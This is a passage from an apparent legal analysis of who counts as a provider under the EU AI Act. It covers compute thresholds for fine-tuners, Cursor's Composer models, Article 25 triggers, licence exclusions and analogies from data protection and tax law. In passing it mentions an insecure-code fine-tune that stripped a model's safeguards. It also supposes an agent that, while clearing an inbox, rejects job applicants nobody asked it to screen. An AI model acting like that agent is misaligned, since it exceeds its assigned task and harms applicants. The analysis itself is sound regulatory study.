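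For models with systemic risk, the evidence is more damaging to the one-third test, because Article 55 does require testing. The Commission justifies the modifier's duties by saying that the original provider cannot foresee what a large modification will do, but Basalt could not have foreseen the effect of 6,000 examples of insecure code either. A fine-tune that removes safeguards from a model with dangerous cyber capabilities also seems to us a significant change in systemic risk on any ordinary reading, however little compute it uses. The Commission could rely on the legal standard in such a case, but it would have to explain why it suggested otherwise in its FAQ.

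Still, giving every fine-tuner of Basalt's model the full set of Article 55 duties would make little sense. Most make harmless changes, and few could afford the required testing. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed a hybrid test that does not depend on compute alone, but any such test would be harder for a small company to apply than the one-third test, which takes a simple division.

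### The Commission's defence

The European Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications may currently meet the one-third threshold, but that the number may grow as companies spend more compute on modifying models. It therefore described the threshold as "primarily forward-looking", and it reserved the right to change its approach.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that almost nobody exceeds the threshold, but a poor one to the evidence on small fine-tunes, because those don't get larger as the industry grows. The prediction came true within eight months, when at least one company released a modified model that used several times as much compute as the original.

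### Cursor's Composer models

Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, a coding model under the Cursor brand, in March 2026 and became part of SpaceX that August. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model was trained. Cursor's researchers compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They continued its pre-training on a large dataset that was mostly code. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. This updated all of the model's parameters.

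Cursor has published rough compute splits for two versions of the model. In a post on 20 March 2026, quoted by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor's *Composer* page reports that 85% of the compute went into the company's own training. Moonshot's public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, gives no figures but is consistent with this, as it refers to Cursor's continued pre-training and "high-compute RL training".

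If three quarters of the compute for Composer 2 came from Cursor, then Cursor used three times as much compute as the base model took, which is nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5 the ratio is 85 to 15, or about 5.7, which is 17 times the threshold. No plausible measurement error would bring either model below the threshold.

Composer also seems to meet the legal standard. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share a base model, so the differences between them come from Cursor's own work. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 61.7% for Composer 2. On the harder tasks in Cursor's own benchmark, the company reports 63.2% for Composer 2.5 and 52.2% for Composer 2.

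Anysphere could still argue that some of its compute doesn't count. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts, and only part of the total to adjust the parameters. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes "directly" to parameter updates, so Anysphere might leave out the compute used to generate attempts. Its published percentages do not show how much that is. But it would have to exclude almost 90% of its own compute to bring Composer 2 below the one-third threshold, and about 94% for Composer 2.5.

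Cursor might also argue that a coding model is not general-purpose. The Commission counts code as text, but it excludes models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently. Cursor's researchers describe Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding, but they say people also use it to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. Composer 2 also began as a general model. This argument looks weak to us, though better than the one about compute.

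Control over the weights is less clear. According to Moonshot, Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted training platform. If Fireworks only rented out the machines and software, Anysphere is the modifier. That seems the more natural conclusion, because Anysphere's researchers chose the data, designed the rewards and built much of the training infrastructure. Composer 2.5 is available only inside Cursor's products, but a model inside an app still counts as placed on the market if customers in the EU can use it. On the published facts, Anysphere would therefore be the provider of both models under the Commission's approach.

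### A modified model with systemic risk of its own

Anysphere may have crossed a second threshold. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so the formula uses the smaller number. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot then trained the model further to make Kimi K2.5, so the total for K2.5 is higher.

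If training the base model took at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that was a quarter of the total, the total for Composer 2 is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For Composer 2.5, it is at least 2 × 10^25. Both are above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. These are rough estimates, and they assume that Cursor measured its percentages in something close to FLOP.

The guidelines' section on modifiers and systemic risk considers only original models that already have systemic risk. But under the general rules on counting compute, a developer that starts from existing weights should include the compute that went into them. A new provider could therefore cross the threshold by adding its own compute to that of a model below it. Anysphere could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer is less capable than the most advanced models, perhaps because it is so specialised. It would first have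 to notify the Commission.

Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Whichever company places that model on the market will be a base developer rather than a modifier, so the one-third test won't apply.

### Chinese base models in American products

The name of Cursor's product did not mention Kimi, the Chinese model it was built on. The House committees found that the use of Kimi became public only after an outside developer identified it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Cursor now names Kimi in its technical report. Anysphere has told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

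The committees focus on national security and American dependence on China, and their report does not cover who is a provider under EU law. But it shows how common it has become for a company to run its own version of someone else's model. Constantin reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day between guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash reported using 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run.

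Airbnb's training compute is not public, but customising a model for customer support would not normally take close to a third of the original compute. If Airbnb used these versions in the EU, the Commission would therefore probably not treat it as a model provider. Alibaba would remain responsible for the modified model, even though it had not made the changes and might not know about them. Orrick, a law firm, reads the guidelines as implying this result for modifications below the one-third threshold, and points out that the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider anything. It suggests one possible exception, based on the Commission's handbook on product law, for a modified model that a company markets under its own name.

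The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing where it came from. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's recommendations include a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components. This list would name both Qwen in Airbnb's assistant and Kimi in Composer. The one-third test treats the two cases differently and leaves Airbnb with nothing to document about its changes to the model.

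## When a wrapper or integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system

Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party can become the provider of a high-risk AI system, however little training compute it uses. The Act has no equivalent article on taking over someone else's model, so the one-third test for models rests only on a recital.

### The three triggers

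According to the summary in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company may take on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose systems, such as chatbots.

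Relabelling matters more for high-risk systems than for models. Russet does not become a model provider by renaming a model that Basalt has already released in Europe. But if Russet sold Indigo's recruiting tool as "Russet Recruit", the new branding alone would make it the provider of a high-risk system, unless its contract with Indigo allocated the duties differently. Russet could avoid this by leaving Indigo's name on the product. This seems harmless to us, because Indigo would remain the provider and knows how the tool works.

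### Substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after its release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. The original provider must carry out that assessment if it makes the change, but a customer that makes the change becomes the provider of the modified system.

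Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the concept to EU product law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
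- someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

A workshop that fits a much more powerful motor to a lawnmower and sells it has probably made a new product, while replacing a worn blade is a repair. The Blue Guide similarly treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and it doesn't require anyone to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't change. The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" is wider in one respect. It doesn't require the risk to increase, so on its wording even a change that makes a system safer could count.

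Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

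Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves the answers open:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies. This seems to us the most likely of the four to make the retailer the provider. Recruitment is still the same listed use, but the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level jobs, and a profile of a good shop assistant is of little use for choosing an accountant.
- The HR department retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. The answer probably depends on whether the vendor planned for this. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.
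- The HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied. We would not normally count this as substantial, since the vendor should have assessed the range of settings it offers.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider but may need a new assessment. Indigo could face the same problem whenever Basalt retires an old version of its model.

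All four answers depend on the first conformity assessment, because the test measures changes against it. The vendor writes this assessment and has an interest in the outcome. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define its scope. A vendor that covers retraining and new job types in advance keeps responsibility for them. If the assessment is narrow, many ordinary adjustments fall outside it, and customers who make them may become providers without realising it.

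Companies could also make many small updates that are each too minor to count as a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether a series of updates has added up to one, but warns that this would create extra work. The paper generally favours keeping routine updates outside the regime. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series, and all three would benefit from that approach. A periodic check still seems sensible to us, because otherwise Indigo could replace most of its tool over two years without ever reassessing it.

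### A recruiting tool made with a prompt

A company can also become a provider without changing the underlying model. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a chat-style general-purpose system that is already on the market and is not high-risk, then builds a recruiting tool that accesses it through an API. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt template and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Under Article 25(1)(c), the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general-purpose system a purpose on the high-risk list.

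Similarly, Indigo would probably be a provider even without Article 25, because it developed the recruiting tool and sells it under its own name, which meets the ordinary definition. An employer that writes such a template only for its own recruiters is also covered, since the Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

Indigo's entire technical contribution might be a page of instructions, but it would still have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. That seems proportionate because the instructions turn a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets an interview. Basalt is unlikely to have tested whether its model ranks older applicants lower, but Indigo can test this without access to the weights by running sample CVs through its own template.

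### Recruiters with a general assistant

The answer is less clear when nobody builds a recruiting tool. In a variant of the example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates manually, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the employer a provider. The same doubt arises when university teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers themselves. If the threshold is low, many ordinary users could become providers of high-risk systems.

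Whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on its task. Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though their use is on the high-risk list, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The European Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly. Converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories can count as preparation, but assessing how well a candidate's profile fits the job description cannot. A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their ability to perform a task, cannot use any of these exemptions.

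On these criteria, asking the assistant to compare candidates' skills looks high-risk to us. Summaries are harder to classify. The Commission accepts that software which displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the rules, and a plain list of a candidate's previous jobs is close to that. But a summary always leaves something out, and a recruiter with 300 applications may never open the originals. If the recruiter asks for a summary of the candidate's strengths for a particular job, the assistant is evaluating the candidate.

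It is also unclear who sets the purpose of a general assistant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that users of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT define its intended purpose by deciding how to use it, and so may take on provider duties. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission's draft also starts with the provider. The assistant itself counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

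In that case, the employer could not become the provider by changing the assistant's purpose, because that trigger covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The assistant's seller would have the provider's duties, and the employer would be a deployer. The employer's legal position could therefore depend on how the seller described the assistant in its sales brochure.

If the seller has effectively excluded recruitment, the employer's own conduct matters more. An instruction to use the assistant to compare all candidates would be good evidence that the employer had changed the assistant's purpose, while a few recruiters doing so on their own initiative would be weaker evidence. This creates a bad incentive, because an employer that writes a careful policy on AI in hiring produces evidence against itself, while one that ignores its recruiters' use of it does not. The Commission could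 reduce the incentive by treating routine use that an employer knowingly tolerates like use that it orders.

### Agents that drift into a high-risk task

An AI agent can take on a high-risk task that nobody chose to give it. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear a shared inbox that contains forty job applications, and the agent sends rejections to ten of the applicants. The agent has filtered job applicants, although neither its vendor nor the employer intended it to. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because it presupposes a deliberate decision about the system's use.

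The Commission's draft mentions agents that coordinate through linked actions, but only where those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. That does not cover an agent that comes across job applications while handling a company's email. The rule on broadly marketed systems may be more useful, because it applies in particular where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A vendor can reasonably foresee this situation if it sells an agent with access to a company's email and places no limits on its tasks. Making the vendor responsible also seems sensible to us, because the vendor can stop the agent from answering applications.

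### Split systems and human reviewers

Under the Commission's draft, Indigo could not escape high-risk status by dividing its tool into modules and claiming that each performs only a narrow procedural task, such as extracting skills from each CV, matching them to the job description, or sorting the results. If the joint outputs of several systems materially influence a decision about a person, the systems count as one, and the modules lose any exemption they could have claimed separately. The Commission says this rule is meant to prevent companies from circumventing the rules through system design. A procedural function can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the individual case.

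Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks the draft effectively closes this route. That is probably right for Indigo, which designs all the modules itself. The outcome is less clear when the modules come from different companies, and Slaughter and May point out that the draft does not settle where a single system begins and ends.

Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a hospital that links four systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its score influences the suggested dose of anaesthetic and the threshold for alarms on the ward. The vendor of the first system releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification by itself, but the other systems now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them with. The alarms may become less reliable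 even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

If an employer links a CV reader, an interview scorer and a ranking tool, treating the combination as one system would at least bring the joint risk under the rules. But the Commission's draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, not who its provider would be. The employer seems the obvious candidate because it connected the parts, but it probably knows less about each part than its vendor does.

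Adding a human reviewer would not help Indigo either. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

One of the Commission's examples is a tool that runs background checks on job applicants and labels them low, medium or high risk. A human formally reviews the results, but an employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before a caseworker has read their files, so the tool materially influences the outcome despite the official procedure. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise warns employers that a tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

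### The guidelines are not final

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. In September, Slaughter and May still called it a draft, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

The Commission must also develop guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, which includes both. In a footnote to its May draft, the Commission wrote that it was preparing the Article 25 guidelines, which would explain the three triggers in more detail. It does not appear to have adopted either set, so the most difficult cases, such as the general assistant and the drifting agent, have no official answer yet.

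The high-risk rules for recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so the Commission still has about a year. Indigo has less time, because it has to design its tool and plan its first conformity assessment before then. It also has few technical standards to work from. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the others are still in development.

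### Use for systems, compute for models

The Act's test for systems depends on what the AI is for, while the test for models in the Commission's guidelines depends mainly on how much compute a company has added. A company can therefore be a provider under one test but not the other. The table applies both tests to the invented companies and to Anysphere.

| Company and product | Compute added to the model | Provider of the model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
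|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo's recruiting tool | None | No | Yes |
| Indigo's tool, sold as "Russet Recruit" | None | No | Yes, normally Russet |
| Willow's writing assistant | None | No | No, if its purpose excludes high-risk uses |
| Fennel's legal model, sold to law firms for contract work | Far below one third | No | Probably not |
| Fennel's legal model, sold to courts to help judges | Far below one third | No | Probably yes |
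| Anysphere's Composer | Several times the original | Probably yes | Probably not, because coding is not a listed use |

Fennel could sell the same weights to law firms and to courts. The training compute would be the same for both, but helping judges research and apply the law is on the Act's high-risk list. Anysphere is in the opposite position from Indigo, because it has changed its base model a great deal but sells the result for a purpose the Act does not treat as high-risk.

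The rules for high-risk systems partly make up for the weakness of the one-third test. Suppose Indigo fine-tunes a model and causes the kind of misbehaviour seen in the insecure-code experiment. The fine-tuning would use far less compute than the threshold, but as the provider of a high-risk system, Indigo would still have to assess the finished tool and manage its risks. If Willow made the same mistake with its writing assistant, neither the one-third test nor the high-risk rules would require it to look for the problem.

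## What a contract can and cannot shift

Two companies can usually agree by contract which of them pays if a regulator imposes a fine, but which of them answers to the regulator usually depends on the law and the facts.

Suppose Basalt's terms of service call Fennel "the sole provider" of any model Fennel fine-tunes and require Fennel to reimburse Basalt for any fine. Courts may well enforce the promise to reimburse, although some national courts might refuse to enforce an indemnity against a regulatory fine. The label doesn't bind the AI Office, which would still consider how much Fennel had changed the model. If Fennel stayed far below the one-third threshold, Basalt would remain the provider and could at most try to recover the fine from Fennel.

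People harmed by an AI product are also not parties to the contract. Their claims depend on liability law, which the European Commission says its guidelines on general-purpose models do not cover. A company that successfully denies being a provider may therefore still owe compensation.

In a few places, however, the rules on AI do let a contract or a licence influence who has which duties towards the regulator.

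### Rebranded high-risk systems

A company that puts its name on an existing high-risk system becomes its provider, but Article 25(1)(a) adds "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". This could mean that Russet can sell Indigo's tool as "Russet Recruit" and leave the provider's legal duties with Indigo. Or it could mean only that the two companies may decide who does the work and who pays for it, while Russet remains responsible to the authorities.

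Suppose Russet has a turnover of €2 billion and Indigo has one of €10 million. If Russet is the provider, it could be fined up to €60 million, which is 3% of its turnover. If Indigo is the provider, the maximum is €300,000, because small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. An indemnity from Indigo would give Russet little protection against the larger fine, since Indigo could not pay €60 million.

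The first reading seems more likely to us. Article 25(1) does not mention contracts for the other two ways of becoming a provider, and companies need no permission to share costs. The European Commission repeats the phrase in a footnote to its draft high-risk guidelines without explaining it. The first reading usually does little harm, because Indigo built the tool and can document it. But it lets a large company sell a high-risk product under its own brand while a much smaller one carries the regulatory risk.

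### The original provider's exit

When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, Article 25(2) releases the original provider from that role but requires it to help its successor. The EU rewrote this duty in July 2026. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the help includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
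- information about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. According to the law firm note A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations and had not been part of any institution's mandate. None of the Omnibus's 47 recitals explains them.

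The original provider can avoid all of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 wording, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, released such a provider from handing over documentation, and the new wording also releases it from the duty to cooperate. Because the amendment also made that duty more expensive, the exemption is now more valuable. If Willow adds one clear sentence to its terms and instructions, it may never have to help an employer that turns its writing assistant into a recruiting tool.

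Indigo cannot use the exit for its recruiting tool, because a system that is already high-risk cannot be "changed into" one. The exit is useful mainly to companies that sell general assistants.

The clause has a drafting problem. It says that "this paragraph" does not apply if the original provider has excluded high-risk uses, but the same paragraph contains the sentence that ends the original provider's role. Read literally, Willow would remain a provider because it had warned its customers, while a competitor that gave no warning would stop being one. The rest of the clause mentions only cooperation and documentation, so a court would probably conclude that the legislature meant to cancel only those duties.

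### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Since July 2026, the text has mentioned suppliers of an "AI model", which the 2024 version did not. Indigo therefore needs such an agreement with Basalt. A&O Shearman points out that the change also affects arrangements within a corporate group, so a company that buys its model from a sister company should not assume it is exempt.

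This agreement does not change who the provider is, since Indigo remains responsible for the recruiting tool. It is meant to give Indigo the information it needs to meet that responsibility. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page reproduces the legislature's reasoning that suppliers involved in training, testing or integration have an important role towards the provider. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes contracts as a way to pass limits on use down the chain, with each integrator adding its own instructions.

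Breaches of Article 25(4) can also lead to fines, but the Act does not say what happens if the two sides cannot agree. Basalt may have thousands of customers and no interest in negotiating with Indigo. It could offer everyone the same terms, with a link to its public documentation, and leave Indigo to decide whether that is enough. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help smaller companies. But the sentence allowing this still lists only tools, services, components and processes, because the Omnibus did not add AI models to it.

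The rule works especially badly for models that anyone can download. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore need a written agreement with an integrator it has never heard of. The licence is a written agreement of sorts, but open-source licences usually permit use of the software and promise nothing else. Fining the developer in such a case would be unreasonable. Indigo would do better to choose a model whose developer is willing to answer questions.

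The exit in Article 25(2) may also conflict with the duty in Article 25(4). If an employer builds a recruiting tool around Willow's assistant, Willow can use the exit as the assistant's original provider. But Willow also supplies a system that is integrated into a high-risk one, so it arguably still has to agree in writing to help, because the exit applies only to Article 25(2). The Commission could resolve this in its planned guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) makes the more general point that real supply chains are often much more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

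### Licences that exclude the EU

A base developer may be able to use a licence to avoid provider status altogether. Basalt normally remains the provider of a model that a customer outside the EU brings to Europe inside a product. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the customer becomes the provider if Basalt has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into products for the EU.

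Some developers' licences exclude Europe, though some go further than others. The Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight language model, in June 2025. Its licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids using the model or its outputs there. These terms seem to meet the Commission's condition.

Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, are narrower. For multimodal models, which process images as well as text, they give no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. But they make an exception for end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app to customers in Paris. Because Meta has accepted that people in Europe will use the model, we doubt that its terms count as an unequivocal exclusion of the EU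 market, so Meta would probably remain the provider. Developers can change their terms with each release, so an integrator needs to check the licence for the exact version it uses.

Suppose Indigo ignores Tencent's licence and sells a recruiting tool in Europe that runs on Hunyuan-A13B. On the Commission's approach, Indigo is the provider of the model as well as the tool. It has to document how Tencent trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. It also needs a copyright policy that respects rights holders who have opted out, although the training finished before Indigo first saw the model. Indigo has none of the records it needs, and it can't easily ask Tencent for them because it is breaking Tencent's licence.

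The usual ways of reducing these duties don't help Indigo:

- A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification. Indigo has not modified the model, so on the wording of the guidelines it has to document all of it. Anysphere, which used several times as much compute as its base model, would have less to explain than a company that trained nothing.
- The exemption for open-source models requires a licence that lets anyone use the model freely. The Commission accepts conditions on attribution and on sharing under the same terms, but a ban on use in Europe goes well beyond that.

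If the excluded model has systemic risk, as Basalt's does, the integrator would also take on the duties in Article 55.

The Commission's rule is defensible. A developer that really stays out of Europe should not become responsible because someone else brings its model there against its wishes. Indigo can read the licence and choose another model. In practice, the rule would amount to a ban on using such models in the EU. The Commission may want this, since it says it aims for all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply.

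The case is weaker when the integrator never saw the licence. If Indigo buys a renamed version of Hunyuan from an American supplier, it could become the provider of a model whose origin it doesn't know. The guidelines do not say whether the exclusion has to be communicated to the company that ends up with the duties.

The rule also has a legal weakness. Indigo neither developed the model nor had it developed, so it could argue in court that the Commission cannot make it the provider through guidelines. Tencent could argue that it never placed the model on the EU market. If both arguments succeeded, a model in use in Europe would have no provider.

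Tencent's argument would depend partly on how it distributes the weights. Uploading a model to a public repository for direct download in the EU normally places it on the market, and the Commission's exception covers only models that reach their first customer outside the EU. If a developer's download page also works in the EU, a sentence in the licence may not keep the model off the European market.

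### Disclaimers in the high-risk guidelines

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a provider cannot keep its system out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The exclusion fails if the product's overall presentation, examples or market positioning promotes those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

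Suppose Willow's terms forbid using its assistant in recruitment, but its website features a personnel manager who used it to shortlist 200 applicants. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk and Willow is its provider. This also limits abuse of Article 25(2), which releases the original provider when someone else takes over that role. An employer that follows the example on the website has not changed the assistant's purpose, so Willow cannot claim that the employer has become the provider.

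According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

Under the two sets of guidelines, a sentence in a licence can free a base developer from the duties for a model, while a similar sentence in terms of service may do nothing for the seller of a system. These positions are consistent if the Commission reads "unequivocal" as a requirement about conduct as well as wording. A developer that bans European use but invoices European customers, or helps an integrator prepare a launch in Germany, contradicts its own ban, so its exclusion should fail for the same reason as Willow's. A developer that blocks European accounts and refuses European orders has a much better claim to the exclusion. The guidelines do not explicitly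 say that conduct counts, but the Commission could easily add this.

Even on that reading, a valid exclusion has very different effects in the two cases. If Willow consistently rules out recruitment and an employer uses the assistant for it anyway, the employer has to assess a use that it chose and can test. If Tencent validly excludes the EU, Indigo has to account for training done in another company's data centre. The first result puts the duty on whoever controls the risky decision, and control is one of the principles Teichmann proposes for dividing duties, along with foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the second case, Indigo controls whether the model enters Europe but had no control over how Tencent made it.

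### How data protection law assigns roles

EU data protection law has dealt with similar disputes for two decades. It puts most duties on the "controller", who determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and fewer on the "processor", who handles data on a controller's behalf. Companies therefore have reason to call themselves processors or to deny having any role.

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, described itself as a processor for those banks. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave the US Treasury access to payment data in response to subpoenas. In November 2006, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that SWIFT was a controller. SWIFT had set its own security standards, chosen to keep a copy of the data in the United States, and negotiated with the Treasury without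 involving the banks. The banks remained partly responsible.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), a German education company that ran a Facebook page argued before the Court of Justice that Facebook alone was responsible for tracking visitors, since the company had no access to their personal data and received only anonymous statistics. The Court found the company jointly responsible because it had enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices by opening the page, and because it could choose criteria for the statistics, such as the audience's age and interests.

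*Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019) concerned an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click on it. The shop said it had no influence over the data or what Facebook did with them. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had chosen to embed the button and gained publicity from it. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

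In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025, an anonymous user of a Romanian classifieds site had posted a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site's operator removed it within an hour of her complaint and claimed to be a neutral host. The Court treated the operator as a controller, jointly with the advertiser, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms allowed it to copy, modify and pass on their content. The operator had presumably written those terms to protect itself, but the Court used them as evidence of its role. The operator therefore could not rely on the exemption for hosts to escape its data protection duties, which included checking for advertisements with sensitive data before publication.

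The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, takes the same approach in its guidelines on controllers and processors, finalised in 2021. It looks at what each party actually does, and treats a contract as useful evidence that cannot override the facts. Joint controllers must still agree on who does what. That agreement settles matters between them, but a person whose data they process can assert their rights against any of them, whatever its terms.

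### Limits of the comparison

This approach fits some parts of the AI Act well. Whether Basalt developed a model on Russet's behalf depends on who specified the work and paid for it. This is much like asking whether SWIFT really acted for its banks, and a clause saying that Russet "is not a provider" should carry as little weight as SWIFT's description of itself.

Other parts of the provider test have no equivalent in data protection law. Controller status depends on influence over purposes and means, while provider status depends partly on whose name is on the product and who first supplied it in the EU. The legislature included these seemingly formal criteria in the definition, so a court cannot ignore them simply because another company had more influence. Article 25(1)(a) also requires courts to respect certain contracts.

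Data protection law also makes it easier than the AI Act does to hold several companies responsible at once. When the Court found that the clothes shop was a controller, Facebook remained one too. Under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, the original provider normally loses that role when a customer takes it on, and under the Commission's rule on EU exclusions, the integrator likewise counts as the provider instead of the base developer. A court that copied the broad approach of *Fashion ID* could therefore give the duties to a company with some influence over the product and release the one that has the records.

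## How tax law looks past legal form

SWIFT called itself a processor but acted as a controller, so the authorities only had to compare its description with its conduct. Tax authorities often face a harder problem, because the taxpayer carried out every step in the documents. For example, a new company was created and shares changed hands, but the only reason for any of it was to pay less tax. For about ninety years, courts have had to decide whether the law requires them to accept the tax saving.

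### A company that lasted six days

The leading American case is the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply given her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She took a longer route:

- On 18 September 1928, she set up a new company, Averill.
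- Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
- On 24 September, she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only assets.
- She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

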